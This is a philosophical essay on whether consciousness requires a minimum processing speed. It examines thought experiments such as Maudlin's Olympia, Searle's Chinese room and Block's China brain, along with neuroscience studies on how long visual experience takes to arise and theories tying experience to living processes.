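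Egan himself is dissatisfied with dust theory, because the universe we live in is more coherent than the theory requires. If every selection of scattered events contained a mind, we would expect most minds to find themselves in chaos. He admits he has never managed to make this objection precise.

### From a slow machine to a string of digits

The physicist Salom (2020) argues in *The hard problem and the measurement problem* that if classical physics can explain consciousness, a brain has no more power to produce experience than the act of writing a certain sequence of digits. He divides the argument into lemmas and theorems so that critics have to say which one is wrong.

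Salom starts from the claim that two agents who behave alike in all relevant ways are either both conscious or both not. A computer-controlled android could therefore be as conscious as a human, and so could an android called Data who exists only in a simulated world. He then argues that the computer running such a closed simulation can be arbitrarily slow, since Data can measure time only by other simulated events. This lets him replace the computer with a wooden device that reads and writes Xs and Os in sand. In the simulation, a door eventually slams on Data's finger. An observer might get one new picture of Data every thousand years, each showing him a tenth of a simulated second later, which makes k about 300 billion.

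Salom then has the device write each new row of symbols below the last one, so that the whole run stays recorded in the sand. Suppose someone returns the device to the first row without erasing anything. It makes the same movements as before, but every symbol it would write is already there. Either Data's pain returns even though the sand doesn't change, or it doesn't return even though the gears turn exactly as before. Finally, Salom introduces a simpler device that copies the rows of the earlier run, moving the sand in the same way as the computing device. He uses a series of hybrids between the two devices to argue that nothing could make one produce experience and the other not. The Xs and Os could just as well be digits, so his conclusion follows. He thinks the most plausible response is to give up the assumption about classical physics.

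The slowness lemma makes the machine easier to inspect, but the step to the digits doesn't depend on it, since a fast computer could copy out its own records just as well. The weakest step is the move from computing to copying. If someone smudges a symbol in the latest row, the computing device may write something different in the next row, whereas the copying device carries on as before because it is reading the old run. Salom accepts that the two are not mathematically equivalent but says that classical physics contains only motions of wood and sand. But classical physics also describes how one motion depends on another, and the two devices differ in that dependence. His starting point is doubtful too, since it implies that an enormous table of answers would be conscious if the table controlled a body in the right way.

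*The conscious tape*, a post on an online forum, asks whether the record even needs to be copied. If consciousness is the output of a computation, a tape that holds the complete output could be conscious while lying still. But the argument for slow minds is that *performing* the right computation is enough, and a motionless tape doesn't perform one. It also isn't the limiting case of a slow machine, because a slow run completes every step, however large k is.

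### Olympia, a machine that hardly does anything

A recording plays the same way whatever happens, so it seems reasonable to require that a conscious system be able to respond differently to different inputs. Maudlin designed a machine called Olympia to show that this requirement causes problems. *Olympia's Beautiful and Profound Mind* notes that Bruno Marchal had independently found a related argument, the movie-graph argument, in 1988.

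Maudlin considers someone who believes that running the right program on the right input is enough for an experience, say a toothache, and that a system can't have the experience unless it performs some non-trivial computation. He adds the assumption that experience depends only on the physical activity going on at the time, so that an inert object nothing interacts with can't make a difference. He builds Olympia as follows:

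1. An ordinary machine, Klara, runs the toothache program. Her memory is a row of water troughs, in which a full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0.
2. The builder rearranges the troughs in the order in which Klara visits them on this run. If she visits one twice, a second trough joined to it by a pipe serves as the same memory location.
3. A moving arm replaces Klara. It travels from left to right, filling and emptying troughs just as she did. It would do the same whatever the troughs contained, so by itself it performs no computation worth the name.
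4. At each trough, the builder adds a float and a spare copy of Klara, frozen at the corresponding step by a block of wood in her gears. If a trough doesn't contain what it did on the original run, the float moves and a chain pulls out the block. That copy of Klara takes over and the arm stops.

Olympia now does what Klara would do on every possible input, so she runs the program and should have a toothache on the original input. But on that input no float moves and no chain tightens. Only the arm and the latches that release the floats are active, and the arm alone was too trivial to have a toothache. The spare Klaras distinguish this case from the arm alone, but they do nothing. The three claims therefore can't all be true, and Maudlin rejects the claim that running a program is enough for consciousness.

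Small changes make the problem worse. A thin piece of metal could be hung between the gears of each frozen Klara, without touching them, so that the gears would jam if the block came out. Olympia could then no longer respond correctly to other inputs, so her toothache should disappear, although nothing in the run has changed. The chains could also rust over many runs until they would snap if pulled, and at some point the toothache should suddenly stop. Maudlin applies the same reasoning to a brain that loses a connection between two episodes in which every neuron fires in exactly the same way. The connection plays no part in either episode, yet a computational functionalist would have to allow that the person might have been conscious only the first time.

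### Replaying activity in the same neurons

In Olympia, the machinery that does the computing is idle. In *Does neural computation feel like something?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) describe a case in which the neurons keep driving one another. They simulated a visual system with two input nodes and five cortical neurons. Green light switches on both inputs and makes all five neurons fire, while red or blue light switches on at most one input and makes only one neuron fire. The researchers recorded every neuron's voltage under green light and then replayed the recording into the same neurons.

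One way to replay the recording is to overwrite each neuron's voltage, which stops the neurons from affecting each other, much as Zuboff's cartridges do. The researchers also used a voltage clamp, a device that compares a neuron's voltage with a target and injects current only if they differ. When they showed the system red light while replaying the green recording, the clamp supplied the missing input, and all five neurons fired. When they showed it green light, the voltages already matched, so the clamp injected no current and the neurons acted on one another as they had the first time. Yet with the clamp on, the system would have responded to any colour as if it were green.

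If experiencing green requires a computation that can tell green from other colours, switching on a device that does nothing would alter or end the experience. The simulation shows only that the clamp can stay idle. It provides no evidence about experience, because the five neurons stand in for whatever computation might produce it in a brain.

One reply is that the clamp hides the neurons' abilities without removing them, just as a wine glass packed in foam is still fragile. Without the clamp, the neurons would still distinguish the colours. Gidon and colleagues count the clamp as part of the system because it changes which states the system can reach. So the dispute is about where the system ends. The reply doesn't work for Olympia's rusted chains, because they are parts of Olympia herself.

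### Where the chain breaks

Three requirements could stop the chain before it reaches dust or digits: that each step cause the next, that the system be able to respond correctly to other inputs, or that the mapping from physical states to computational states obey strict rules. They give different verdicts:

| Run | Each step causes the next | Right response to other inputs | Strict rules for mapping |
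|---|---|---|---|
| Slow run | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Long pauses | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Two minds taking turns | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Distant parts that exchange signals | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Scattered neurons on cartridges | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out once the order goes |
| Counter or dust | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Copied recording | Ruled out | Ruled out | Allowed |
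| Olympia with her spare Klaras | Ruled out | Allowed | Doubtful |
| Neurons with an idle clamp | Allowed | Ruled out, if the clamp is part of the system | Allowed |

The causal requirement comes closest to Maudlin's own view. He thinks a silicon or even a hydraulic brain might be conscious, but that active causal connections must support its program. The requirement needs careful wording, because Olympia's arm also reaches each trough as a result of passing the one before. The *contents* of one state must produce the contents of the next, as they do in Klara and in a slow simulation. In *Conscious Computations*, Hardcastle defends computational theories by arguing that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm and the actual computations. A defender could use that distinction to argue that Olympia has the right abilities but on this run doesn't carry out the computation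 that matters.

*Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness* calls the second requirement counterfactual sensitivity, the ability to respond correctly to arbitrary inputs. This requirement rules out recordings, but its defenders have to accept that a piece of metal can end a toothache even if nothing touches it. Some theorists will accept this and reject Maudlin's assumption that only current activity matters. Gidon and colleagues point out that on integrated information theory, a brain could be conscious while all its neurons were silent, because consciousness depends on what the neurons *could* do to one another.

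Rules about which mappings count are most effective against the dust case. Klein (2019) connects Maudlin's work with "exploding implementation" arguments, which attribute computations to any sufficiently complex object. A commenter on *The conscious tape* describes how this might work for a rock. One would record the rock's successive states, pair each with a state of a conscious mind, and read the mind's history off the resulting table, though the table, not the rock, would supply that history. A reasonable rule would require a mapping that someone could state before knowing how the run turns out. A slow serial simulation passes this test, since one can say in advance that only the states at the end of each round count. The counter fails this test, because one must already know the brain's next state to know when to look. Olympia is a harder case, because Maudlin defines each of its states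 as *either* the arm's being over a certain trough *or* a spare Klara's being in a certain state, which hardly looks like a natural division of the machine.

It is hard to say what makes a mapping natural. In *Are algorithms always arbitrary?*, Percy (2024) identifies three choices needed before a physical system counts as running a particular algorithm: where the system ends, which of its features are inputs and outputs, and what their states mean. An observer can make these choices for a laptop but not for consciousness, because whether you have experiences would then depend on how I look at you. Percy thinks computational theories might still find a principled answer, but he hasn't seen one yet.

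Slowness might be a problem only for the first choice. Everything interacts with its surroundings to some extent, and a memory that has to last a century between steps is exposed to more heat, dust and decay than one that has to last a microsecond. Suppose a system ends where outside influences become stronger than those among its own parts. A slow enough machine might not count as a system if we measure these influences per second of clock time, but if we measure them per computational step, a slow machine with a well-protected memory qualifies as easily as a fast one. Anyone who thinks consciousness requires a minimum speed would need a reason to measure per second.

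## Slow rooms and giant brains: speed relative to the surroundings

People who doubt that a slow machine could be conscious often picture someone at a desk with a pencil, or a crowd passing messages, and find it absurd that this could be a mind. They seldom think about how to measure the influences among the machine's parts. Three well-known thought experiments rely on such pictures. The processes they describe would be extraordinarily slow, but they are also strange in other ways, so slowness may not be what makes people doubt that they could produce a mind.

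### A room, a nation and a pile of paper

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read. A rule book in English tells him which symbols to hand back in response to which others, identifying them only by their shapes. Chinese speakers outside read his symbols as answers to questions about a story, and the answers are as good as a native speaker's. But he understands none of it, so he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. Some critics reply that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that if he memorized the rules and did all the work in his head, the whole system would be inside him and he would still understand no Chinese.

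Searle presents his argument as one about understanding, but Dennett (1987) argues in *Fast Thinking* that it depends on what it is like to be the man in the room, and therefore on consciousness. Searle doesn't discuss how long the man would take to answer. Dennett cites an estimate by Terrence Sejnowski that a brain performs about 10^15 operations per second. If the rule book simulated a brain and Searle carried out one operation per second, simulating one second of brain activity would take him about 32 million years.

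In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block replaces the single worker with the population of China. An enormous table describes a person's mind, and each line lists a current state, an input, the output to produce and the next state. Each citizen handles one line. Satellites display a letter for the current state, and when the letter and the input match a citizen's line, that citizen radios a command to an artificial body and changes the letter. Block doubts that there is anything it is like to be this system.

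In Block's version, only one citizen acts at each step, so the billion people make up a serial machine. Later versions often have each citizen imitate a neuron instead. Block imagines the citizens realizing a human mind for an hour. If each step takes a citizen two seconds, and the table divides each simulated second into a thousand steps, the simulation runs 2,000 times slower than real time (k = 2,000) and covers only 1.8 simulated seconds in that hour.

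In the pen-and-paper argument, one person writes out the whole computation by hand. A website of arguments about computational functionalism, announced in 2025, gives a version that Vasco reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum. According to this version, if an algorithm is conscious when a computer runs it, someone could carry it out on paper and produce the same experience, even the experience of being you at this second. The writer could start a thousand years from now and take a thousand years to finish, and the experience would still seem to last a second. On Sejnowski's figure, finishing in a thousand years would actually take about 32,000 people writing at once, each completing one operation per second.

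Vasco objects that a digital computer performs only AND, OR and NOT operations, and sees no way for any set of these to be conscious. This objection would apply equally to the fastest computer in the world. A commenter replies that if every process in your brain slowed down, your moments of experience would take longer by the clock but would still be real. Vasco answers that the closest real case is a cryopreserved brain, which is probably not conscious. But a slow calculation is still running, unlike a frozen brain, which has more or less stopped.

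The website suggests two responses for computational functionalists. They can accept the conclusion and deny that weirdness is evidence of falsehood, provided they don't then reject rival theories for being weird. Or they can add a "spatiotemporal intensity constraint", so that a computation has to be concentrated enough in space and time. The website doesn't give a formula, but a simple one would be

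intensity = operations / (volume × clock time).

Slowing a brain by a factor of 1,000, or spreading it over 1,000 times the volume at its normal speed, would cut its intensity by a factor of 1,000. The slowed brain could regain its original intensity by shrinking to a tenth of its length in each direction. A constraint of this kind would therefore not set one minimum speed for all minds. According to the website, such constraints are also hard to motivate and give up part of what made functionalism attractive.

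### Changing one feature at a time

Douglas Hofstadter and Dennett reprinted Searle's paper in their anthology *The Mind's I* (1981) and responded by changing one feature of the room at a time to see which ones the intuition depends on. Suber (1989), in *Mind and Baud Rate*, suspects that speed is one of them. He thinks the room's slowness alone gives Searle's conclusion great intuitive appeal, since we struggle to see how anything that works like a post office could be intelligent. If speed is irrelevant to having a mind, the example misleads us by changing a feature that our intuitions handle badly.

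We can test this suspicion by imagining that the nation of China works faster. Block considers the objection that the nation would be too slow to hold a conversation or play bridge. He answers that his argument needs only a possible system of little people who work in normal time, and he finds it just as doubtful that this faster system has experiences. The textbook chapter *Four Challenges to Functionalism* likewise concedes that the nation could never work fast enough, but holds that we can understand the case well enough to ask whether the system has mental states like ours. So Block's argument doesn't rely on slowness, even if slowness makes some readers more receptive to it.

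The blog post *Not so fast, says Daniel Dennett* instead imagines a Rube Goldberg device, a contraption that does simple things in needlessly complicated ways, shrunk until it works as fast as a computer. According to the post, if an ordinary computer with the same abilities could think, there is no good reason to deny that the contraption is conscious. Shrinking the device changes its size as well as its speed, so the example doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of speed. But if someone doubts the fast version less, their original doubt may have been about clumsiness.

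A mind can also be slowed down while everything else keeps its normal speed. Block imagines a race of beings who seem almost inanimate until we watch them in time-lapse films, which show them telling each other that they can make sense of us only in enormously slowed films. Most people will readily accept that these beings have minds, and Block thinks it would be crudely behaviouristic to treat the time scale as all-important.

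The films show only behaviour, which Block does not accept as proof that the nation of China has experiences. *The China Brain* (1978), an abridged version of his paper, gives a reason for treating the nation differently. People designed the nation to imitate us, which explains its screams and winces without assuming that it feels pain. Nobody designed the time-lapse beings to imitate anyone. But a simulated brain is a deliberate imitation at any speed. The time-lapse case therefore removes an objection to slow simulations but is not evidence that they have experiences.

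Thought experiments about slow minds also tend to give a misleading picture of scale. Searle ridicules the idea that a person together with "bits of paper" might understand Chinese. When Hofstadter and Dennett misquoted this as "a few slips of paper", Searle protested, and Dennett asked in The New York Review of Books how he could think the difference was so dramatic. Both phrases suggest an amount of paper that would fit on a desk. But a human brain has around 10^14 connections between neurons, and at a thousand connections to a sheet, just to list them once would take a stack of ordinary paper about 10,000 kilometres high.

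The nation of China may also be far too small. *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan, 1987) discusses Paul and Patricia Churchland's calculation that an adequate version of Block's system would need at least 10^30,000,000 workers, a crowd too large for anyone to have intuitions about. This number is roughly how many on-off patterns 100 million cells can form.

Another possible source of doubt is that the workers have minds of their own. Block tests this by imagining people smaller than electrons who fly spaceships in fleets that behave exactly like atoms. If you lived among these atoms, they would gradually replace the ones in your body. Block thinks you would still feel pain, because the chemistry of your neurons would be the same. This system and the fast version of the nation both run at normal speed and rely on little people, yet he judges them differently. He concludes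 that our intuitions partly reflect a reasonable view that mental states depend on having a psychology or a neurophysiology like ours.

So slowness probably strengthens the intuition in all three thought experiments, but Searle and Block would keep their doubts without it. The examples therefore aren't evidence for a minimum speed, and showing that speed doesn't matter wouldn't answer Searle or Block.

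### Thinking fast enough to act

Dennett gives a different reason why speed matters. He calls it "of the essence" for intelligence because a creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time to protect itself isn't intelligent in any practical sense, however complex it is. He says that claiming a slow program has everything that matters is like defending missile-interception software that runs a thousand times too slowly to intercept anything.

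Dennett uses the same point to explain why brains work in parallel. In a flat, two-dimensional creature, nerves couldn't pass over one another, but their signals could take turns at the crossings, like cars at traffic lights. The creature could still compute whatever we can, only more slowly. A serial computer is similarly slowed by doing one thing at a time. Dennett also suggests that molecules inside neurons might do so much computing that no electronic machine could keep up, though he admits this is speculative. Supercomputers passed Sejnowski's estimate of 10^15 operations per second in 2008, but as Dennett warned, that estimate may be orders of magnitude too low.

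He then compares two machines that run the same program. One is made of beer cans tied together with string and runs a million times more slowly than the other, too slowly to steer a body through a street. Dennett says that we may therefore call only the fast machine "literally a mind". But he denies that speed above some critical level has a "mysterious emergent effect". If events around it took a hundred times longer, an intelligent creature could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing.

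This supports the claim that a creature must act in time, but it doesn't follow that one that acts too late experiences nothing. Dennett leaves the question of machine consciousness for another occasion. He also mentions patients with Parkinson's disease whose brains, on one hypothesis, are normal but terribly slow. Their condition is crippling, but nobody would conclude that they feel nothing.

Suppose a woman's brain and body run a hundred times more slowly than ours, and she is dreaming in a dark, silent room. She couldn't wake in time to escape a fire in our world, but she could in a world that was also a hundred times slower. As long as nothing from outside reaches her, though, her brain does the same thing in both worlds. If experience required a pace that matched the surroundings, she would be dreaming in the slow world and experiencing nothing in ours.

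One could accept this result by insisting that consciousness includes an ability to deal with the actual world. As Eric Schwitzgebel notes in *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism*, functionalists can require particular kinds of concrete inputs and outputs. But they would need to explain why the inputs must also arrive at a particular rate. A person with a normal brain would still have experiences in a world a thousand times faster than ours, even though they would see only a blur.

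Suber therefore distinguishes the speed a creature needs to survive from the speed, if any, that its brain needs to be conscious. He calls these the external and internal baud rates, after a unit of communication speed. Dennett's argument is about the external rate. Suber adds that if there is no minimum internal rate, people carrying pennies between pails light years apart could make up an intelligence, given the right pattern of exchanges.

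### The luminous room

Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a machine think?*, argue that Searle's example misleads us in the same way as an imaginary objection to James Clerk Maxwell. In 1864 Maxwell proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A critic might have asked him to picture a man in a dark room waving a magnet up and down. According to Maxwell, the magnet sends out electromagnetic waves, but the room remains pitch-black. The critic would conclude that electromagnetic waves can't be enough to produce light.

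The Churchlands give Maxwell two replies. He could say that the example is misleading because the magnet moves about 10^15 times too slowly. (A man performing one operation per second happens to be slower than Sejnowski's brain by the same factor.) Or he could say that the room *is* full of light, but that the light is too feeble and its wavelength too long for human eyes. Both replies show that the darkness of the room doesn't refute Maxwell's theory. The Churchlands conclude that, similarly, just picturing the Chinese room can't tell us that it contains no understanding.

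The two replies differ in what they imply about slow minds. If experience is like electromagnetic radiation in general, a slow run has it and we merely fail to recognize it, but if experience is like visible light, a slow run may lack it altogether. The analogy doesn't settle which comparison is right. The second reply also suggests that a slow experience would be faint. The magnet's waves are faint because a charge that swings back and forth over a fixed distance radiates power in proportion to the fourth power of its frequency, so halving the frequency cuts the power to a sixteenth. Nobody has shown that slowing a brain weakens experience in a comparable way.

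Another example from physics shows how a speed requirement could be about speed relative to the surroundings. Suber mentions that a balloon shrinks if someone cools the air inside, because slower molecules push less hard on the rubber. But it shrinks only because the rubber and the outside air push as hard as before. If their motions also slowed to match, the balloon would keep its size.

A piece of sodium comes closer to having a true minimum. Dim violet light knocks electrons out of it, but bright red light doesn't, because each packet of light carries an energy equal to Planck's constant h times its frequency f. An electron escapes only if

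hf > W,

where W is the energy that holds it in the metal. Making the light brighter adds more packets, none of which carries enough energy. So some phenomena do need a high frequency in clock time. But physicists can identify what sets the minimum, since W stays the same when the light's frequency falls. Whoever thinks that experience would vanish from a uniformly slowed brain has to find something that plays the part of W.

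Churchland and Churchland don't claim that minds have a minimum speed. They discuss Searle's "Chinese gym", in which many people work in parallel like the units of a neural network. They point out that with one person for each neuron and a child for each connection, the gym would need 10^14 people, more than the population of 10,000 Earths. But if someone assembled this system with every pathway in place, they think it would be a "large, slow, oddly made but still functional brain", and that we should assume it could think unless we had evidence against it.

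Searle (1990) replies in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* that light is a bad comparison because physical causes fully explain it. Electromagnetic waves have physical effects, whereas symbols as such have no power except to cause the program's next step. The same symbols could stand for Chinese words, chess moves or stock prices. If the Churchlands mean the program in the abstract, he argues, it has no physical powers and the comparison with light fails. If they mean the physics of the machine that runs it, the comparison may hold, but it no longer supports what he calls strong AI, the view that the right program is enough for a mind whatever hardware runs it.

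Searle's answer does not depend on speed. He applies it to serial and parallel machines alike, since both can compute the same functions. His dilemma still helps in thinking about slow minds, because a program does not specify how fast it runs, so a minimum speed would have to be a requirement on the machine. Anyone who objects that Searle's room is literally just too slow therefore agrees with him that the right program is not enough.

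## Whether brains show a minimum speed for experience

If consciousness has a minimum speed, brains are the obvious place to look for it, since they are the only systems that almost everyone agrees are conscious. Psychologists' estimates of how long a brain takes to turn light on the retina into a visual experience range from about 150 to 450 milliseconds. These estimates describe typical delays and don't show that a slower brain would lack experience. Even the theories that tie experience most closely to real time give little reason to think it would.

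### How long vision takes to become conscious

The neuroscientist Stephen Fleming and the philosopher Matthias Michel estimate that people consciously see an event 350 to 450 milliseconds after it happens. A baseball thrown at 100 miles per hour reaches the batter in about 375 milliseconds, so on this estimate he hits it at about the time he consciously sees it leave the pitcher's hand. He doesn't notice the delay because he experiences the swing and the ball's arrival as happening together, even though the experience itself comes late.

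In *Looking ahead*, Fleming and Michel connect conscious vision with planning and "sensory horizons", the distances over which animals can detect things. A fish in murky water sees a predator at the last moment and has to react at once. An animal on land can often see danger from far away, so it has time to build a more reliable picture and plan an escape.

Their main evidence is postdiction, in which a later event changes how someone sees an earlier one. In *Feature integration within discrete time windows*, Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog (2019) showed people a vertical line for 20 milliseconds, followed by pairs of lines that appeared further and further out on either side. This looks like two streams moving apart. Viewers don't see the first line, because the later lines mask it. But if its lower half sits slightly to the left or right of its upper half, the whole stream seems to have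 the same offset, even though the other lines are straight. If a later line has the opposite offset, the two cancel out and viewers can only guess the direction of the offset.

Ten observers watched streams that lasted 750 milliseconds. The researchers had adjusted the offsets so that each observer got the direction right about 75 per cent of the time when only one line had an offset. When an opposite offset followed 290 or 450 milliseconds after the first, accuracy fell to about chance. At 570 milliseconds the offsets no longer cancelled, and the observers reported the later one. The researchers then explained the set-up and asked the same observers to report only the first offset. At 290 milliseconds nobody could do it, and at 450 milliseconds about half of them could. So the brain combined the offsets over at least 290 milliseconds in everyone, and up to 450 milliseconds in some.

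A second experiment showed that closeness in time isn't enough to make offsets merge. Observers saw one offset in the first line, an opposite one after 330 milliseconds and a third after 490. The first two merged, but the third stayed separate, although it came only 160 milliseconds after the second. Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues conclude that the brain collects information unconsciously over a window of time, and that people perceive everything in the window at once when it ends. They also cite a study in which a cue shown up to 400 milliseconds after a stimulus made people more likely to detect the stimulus.

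Fleming and Michel reason that if an event at 400 milliseconds can still change how someone sees a line, that person hadn't yet consciously seen the line. But people might see the first offset early and then lose it when the brain revises their experience, leaving no memory of the earlier version. Dennett and Marcel Kinsbourne argued in 1992 that no behaviour could distinguish these two accounts. Turner, Hogendoorn and Gwilliams, in *On the speed of conscious perception*, agree, but they think evidence about neural circuits might eventually favour one account. They say Fleming and Michel confuse the period over which the brain combines information with the time at which an experience occurs.

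Fleming and Michel cite a 1995 experiment by Cowan and Greenspahn. A target appeared on the left of a screen and then, on half the trials, on the right 100 milliseconds later, so that it seemed to move across. People had to respond either when it passed the midpoint or when it reached the end. If they first saw the target at the end and the brain filled in the movement afterwards, they should have responded sooner to the end than to the midpoint, but their reaction times were the same. Turner and colleagues reply that a fast account can predict this too, if the brain updates its estimate of the whole recent path each time a signal arrives.

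Some evidence also suggests that information is available early and then lost. In masking experiments by Lachter and Durgin, people were much better at detecting a masked target when they answered quickly than when they answered slowly. Fleming and Michel could say that the quick answers relied on unconscious perception, so the original dispute would remain.

In *Too slow to see?*, Arstila and Railo (2026) think that conscious vision can emerge after about 200 milliseconds, soon enough to guide action, and that Fleming and Michel rely too heavily on rare postdictive effects. In *Behavioral and electrophysiological evidence for fast emergence of visual consciousness*, Railo, Revonsuo and Koivisto (2015) asked people to report whether they had consciously seen a stimulus. The fastest reliable reports came just over 200 milliseconds after it appeared. Whatever produced the experience must have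 happened before the report, so the widespread activity that global workspace theory associates with consciousness, which began at around 300 milliseconds, came too late to have produced it. This argument assumes that the quick reports were reports of experience, and the researchers say they ruled out reflexive, unconscious responses.

In *Conscious vision*, De Jong objects that the slow estimate makes experience seem too discrete and serial. If he is right, there may be no single moment at which a sight becomes conscious, since someone might see that something is moving before seeing its shape.

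### Why a delay isn't a speed limit

Even if conscious vision takes 400 milliseconds in a human brain at its usual pace, that doesn't show that the same brain would have no experience if it took longer. If the brain is slowed by a factor of k = 1,000, the process takes 400 seconds by a clock beside it, but still 400 milliseconds in simulated time. To find a minimum speed, researchers would have to slow brains down evenly until experience stopped, but nobody in these experiments had a slowed brain.

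One result might suggest that clock time matters. In *Processing load, and not stimulus evidence, determines the duration of unconscious visual feature integration*, Vogelsang, Drissi-Daoudi and Herzog (2023) shortened the gaps between the lines from 20.8 to 4.2 milliseconds, so that about 16 lines appeared in the time that 10 had taken. The window lasted about as long as before, although it should have become shorter if it closed after a certain number of lines. In the faster stream, an opposite offset at 350 milliseconds determined 58.9 per cent of the answers. This was close to the 57.2 per cent for an offset at the same time in the ordinary stream, and well below the 72.3 per cent for an offset in the same position in the sequence.

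The researchers conclude that the window depends on "absolute time", by which they mean time rather than the number of lines. They sped up the stimulus but not the brain, so their experiment doesn't show whether the window depends on clock time or on the pace of the brain's own processes. If they could slow an observer and the display together by a factor of 1,000, a window that depends on the brain's pace would last about seven minutes, while one that depends on clock time would still last less than half a second.

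Two further experiments by Vogelsang and colleagues suggest that the length of the window varies with what the brain has to do. The window did not lengthen when they spread the first offset over three lines, but it did when they added a pair of opposite offsets that cancelled each other and gave the brain more to process. The window also varies from person to person, and nobody would conclude that people with longer windows are less conscious.

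Turner and colleagues mention that people can judge in about 150 milliseconds whether a picture contains an animal, and can repeat random speech sounds in about 200. If Fleming and Michel are right that consciousness is slow, people do these things before they have the relevant experience. Consciousness would then belong with the slower processes of weighing evidence and planning, and rapid responses would be poor evidence of what it needs.

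### Living things and continuous time

Some theorists tie consciousness to real time for reasons that don't depend on these measurements. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. Noema's *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* quotes him as saying that for living systems, unlike algorithms, time is "physical, continuous and inescapable". An organism must constantly resist the decay that the second law of thermodynamics would otherwise cause. Seth adds that experience itself flows and doesn't jump from one state to the next.

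The point about decay shows how a minimum speed could arise. Suppose that a brain's proteins break down at a rate d, and that its cells can replace them at a maximum rate r. If someone slows the replacement by a factor of k and leaves the breakdown alone, the brain can maintain itself only as long as

r/k ≥ d, or k ≤ r/d.

If the brain can replace proteins five times as fast as they break down, it can't survive for long with k above 5 and decay at its normal rate. The rate of decay sets the threshold, much as the energy W does for electrons in sodium. But uniform slowdown also divides the decay rate d by k, so the ratio of repair to decay stays the same and the brain stays alive however slowly it runs. The minimum speed for survival is therefore relative to the rate of decay. The need to resist decay doesn't support the claim that being alive requires a certain pace in clock time, though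 Seth could add that claim separately.

So on Seth's view, a uniformly slowed brain should keep its experience, provided that the body and the processes of decay slow down too, but a digital simulation probably has no experience, and running it faster wouldn't help. This is because the simulated cells repair themselves only in the simulation. The computer does need upkeep, since ordinary memory chips leak charge and the machine has to refresh them many times a second. But engineers separate this upkeep from the program, whereas in a neuron, the processes that keep the cell alive also affect the signals it sends.

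*On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* notes that Seth is open to consciousness in AI systems that are "in some relevant sense alive". Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. If so, a machine that isn't alive might have what consciousness needs, and its speed would matter only if the relevant property depended on speed.

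The argument that experience flows is weaker, because it assumes that if experience seems smooth, the physical process behind it must be smooth too. If Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues are right, people perceive things at separate moments hundreds of milliseconds apart, yet the world doesn't seem to them to stutter. Their theory is controversial but coherent, so smooth experience doesn't obviously require a smooth physical process. Even if it does, the process in a slowed brain is still smooth.

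### Brains as a different kind of computer

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru (2025) defend "biological computationalism", the view that brains compute, but not in the way digital computers do. The blog post *Biological vs Artificial Consciousness* (2025) summarizes its three components. Neurons fire in discrete spikes, which interact with continuously changing chemical gradients and voltage fields. The brain has no separate software, because its activity changes the tissue that carries it out. The brain's limited energy supply constrains how it works.

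A uniformly slowed brain keeps all of this. Its spikes still interact with a continuous background, and its activity still changes its tissue. Its power use would fall, however. A human brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second. Slowed by a factor of 1,000, it would use only 20 milliwatts, but it would still use 20 joules for each simulated second. If the relevant limit is the energy used by each piece of processing, slowing the brain changes nothing relevant. The lower power would matter only if consciousness needed a certain number of watts, and the theory gives no obvious reason to think it does.

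A digital simulation lacks the continuous background at any speed, though a slower simulation can approximate it a little better. On a given processor, cutting the time step from 0.1 to 0.001 milliseconds multiplies both the number of steps and k by 100, and the simulated voltages then follow the real ones more closely. But no finite number of steps makes the process continuous, and the program remains separate from the hardware. So if consciousness requires the features that Milinkovic and Aru describe, the simulation has no experience.

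*Biological vs Artificial Consciousness* questions whether consciousness requires them. It accepts the first two components as a description of the brain but suggests that the limits on energy are incidental to consciousness. It adds that there may be more than one way to produce consciousness, and that the theory doesn't settle whether a virtual brain that simulated all these features would be conscious. The paper's own view is that it would be.

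### Resonance and the size of a conscious system

Tam Hunt and Jonathan Schooler's resonance theory gives physical speeds a more direct role. They think that all matter has at least a trace of experience, and that small conscious systems combine into larger ones when they oscillate together. How far such a system can extend depends on how quickly signals travel between its parts and how often the parts oscillate. As a simple version of the limit, suppose that signals must be able to cross the system within one cycle. If v is the signal speed and f is the frequency, the maximum size is

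L = v/f.

If signals travel at 10 metres per second and there are 40 cycles per second (both round figures), then L, the distance a signal travels in one cycle, is 25 centimetres, which is enough to span a human brain.

Uniform slowdown divides both v and f by k, so L stays the same. In a brain that runs 1,000 times more slowly, signals travel at 1 centimetre per second, but each cycle lasts 25 seconds, so the signals still cover 25 centimetres per cycle. The theory therefore implies that the slowed brain is as unified as before. If only the signals slowed, to 1 metre per second, and the oscillations stayed at 40 cycles per second, L would shrink to 2.5 centimetres, and one mind might break up into several. If only the oscillations slowed, L would grow.

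A simulation of the same brain only stores its oscillations as numbers. The chip has electrical rhythms of its own, at perhaps a billion cycles per second, and under the theory, those might involve some experience. But the chip would have much the same rhythms when running a spreadsheet, so there is no reason to think the experience would be the simulated person's. Changing k would affect this conclusion only if Hunt and Schooler held that some particular frequency matters in clock time, which the formula for L doesn't require.

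### Rejecting functionalism or only some hardware

An objection to slow simulations may reject computational functionalism, or it may only rule out certain machines. To separate such claims, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, sort objections to digital consciousness into three levels, depending on whether the machine supposedly lacks the right inputs and outputs (level 1), the right algorithm (level 2) or the right physical make-up (level 3). They also assign each objection a degree of force. A degree 1 objection holds that consciousness depends on something other than, or in addition to, computation, but doesn't directly rule out digital consciousness. A degree 2 objection holds that digital consciousness faces serious practical obstacles, and a degree 3 objection holds that it is impossible.

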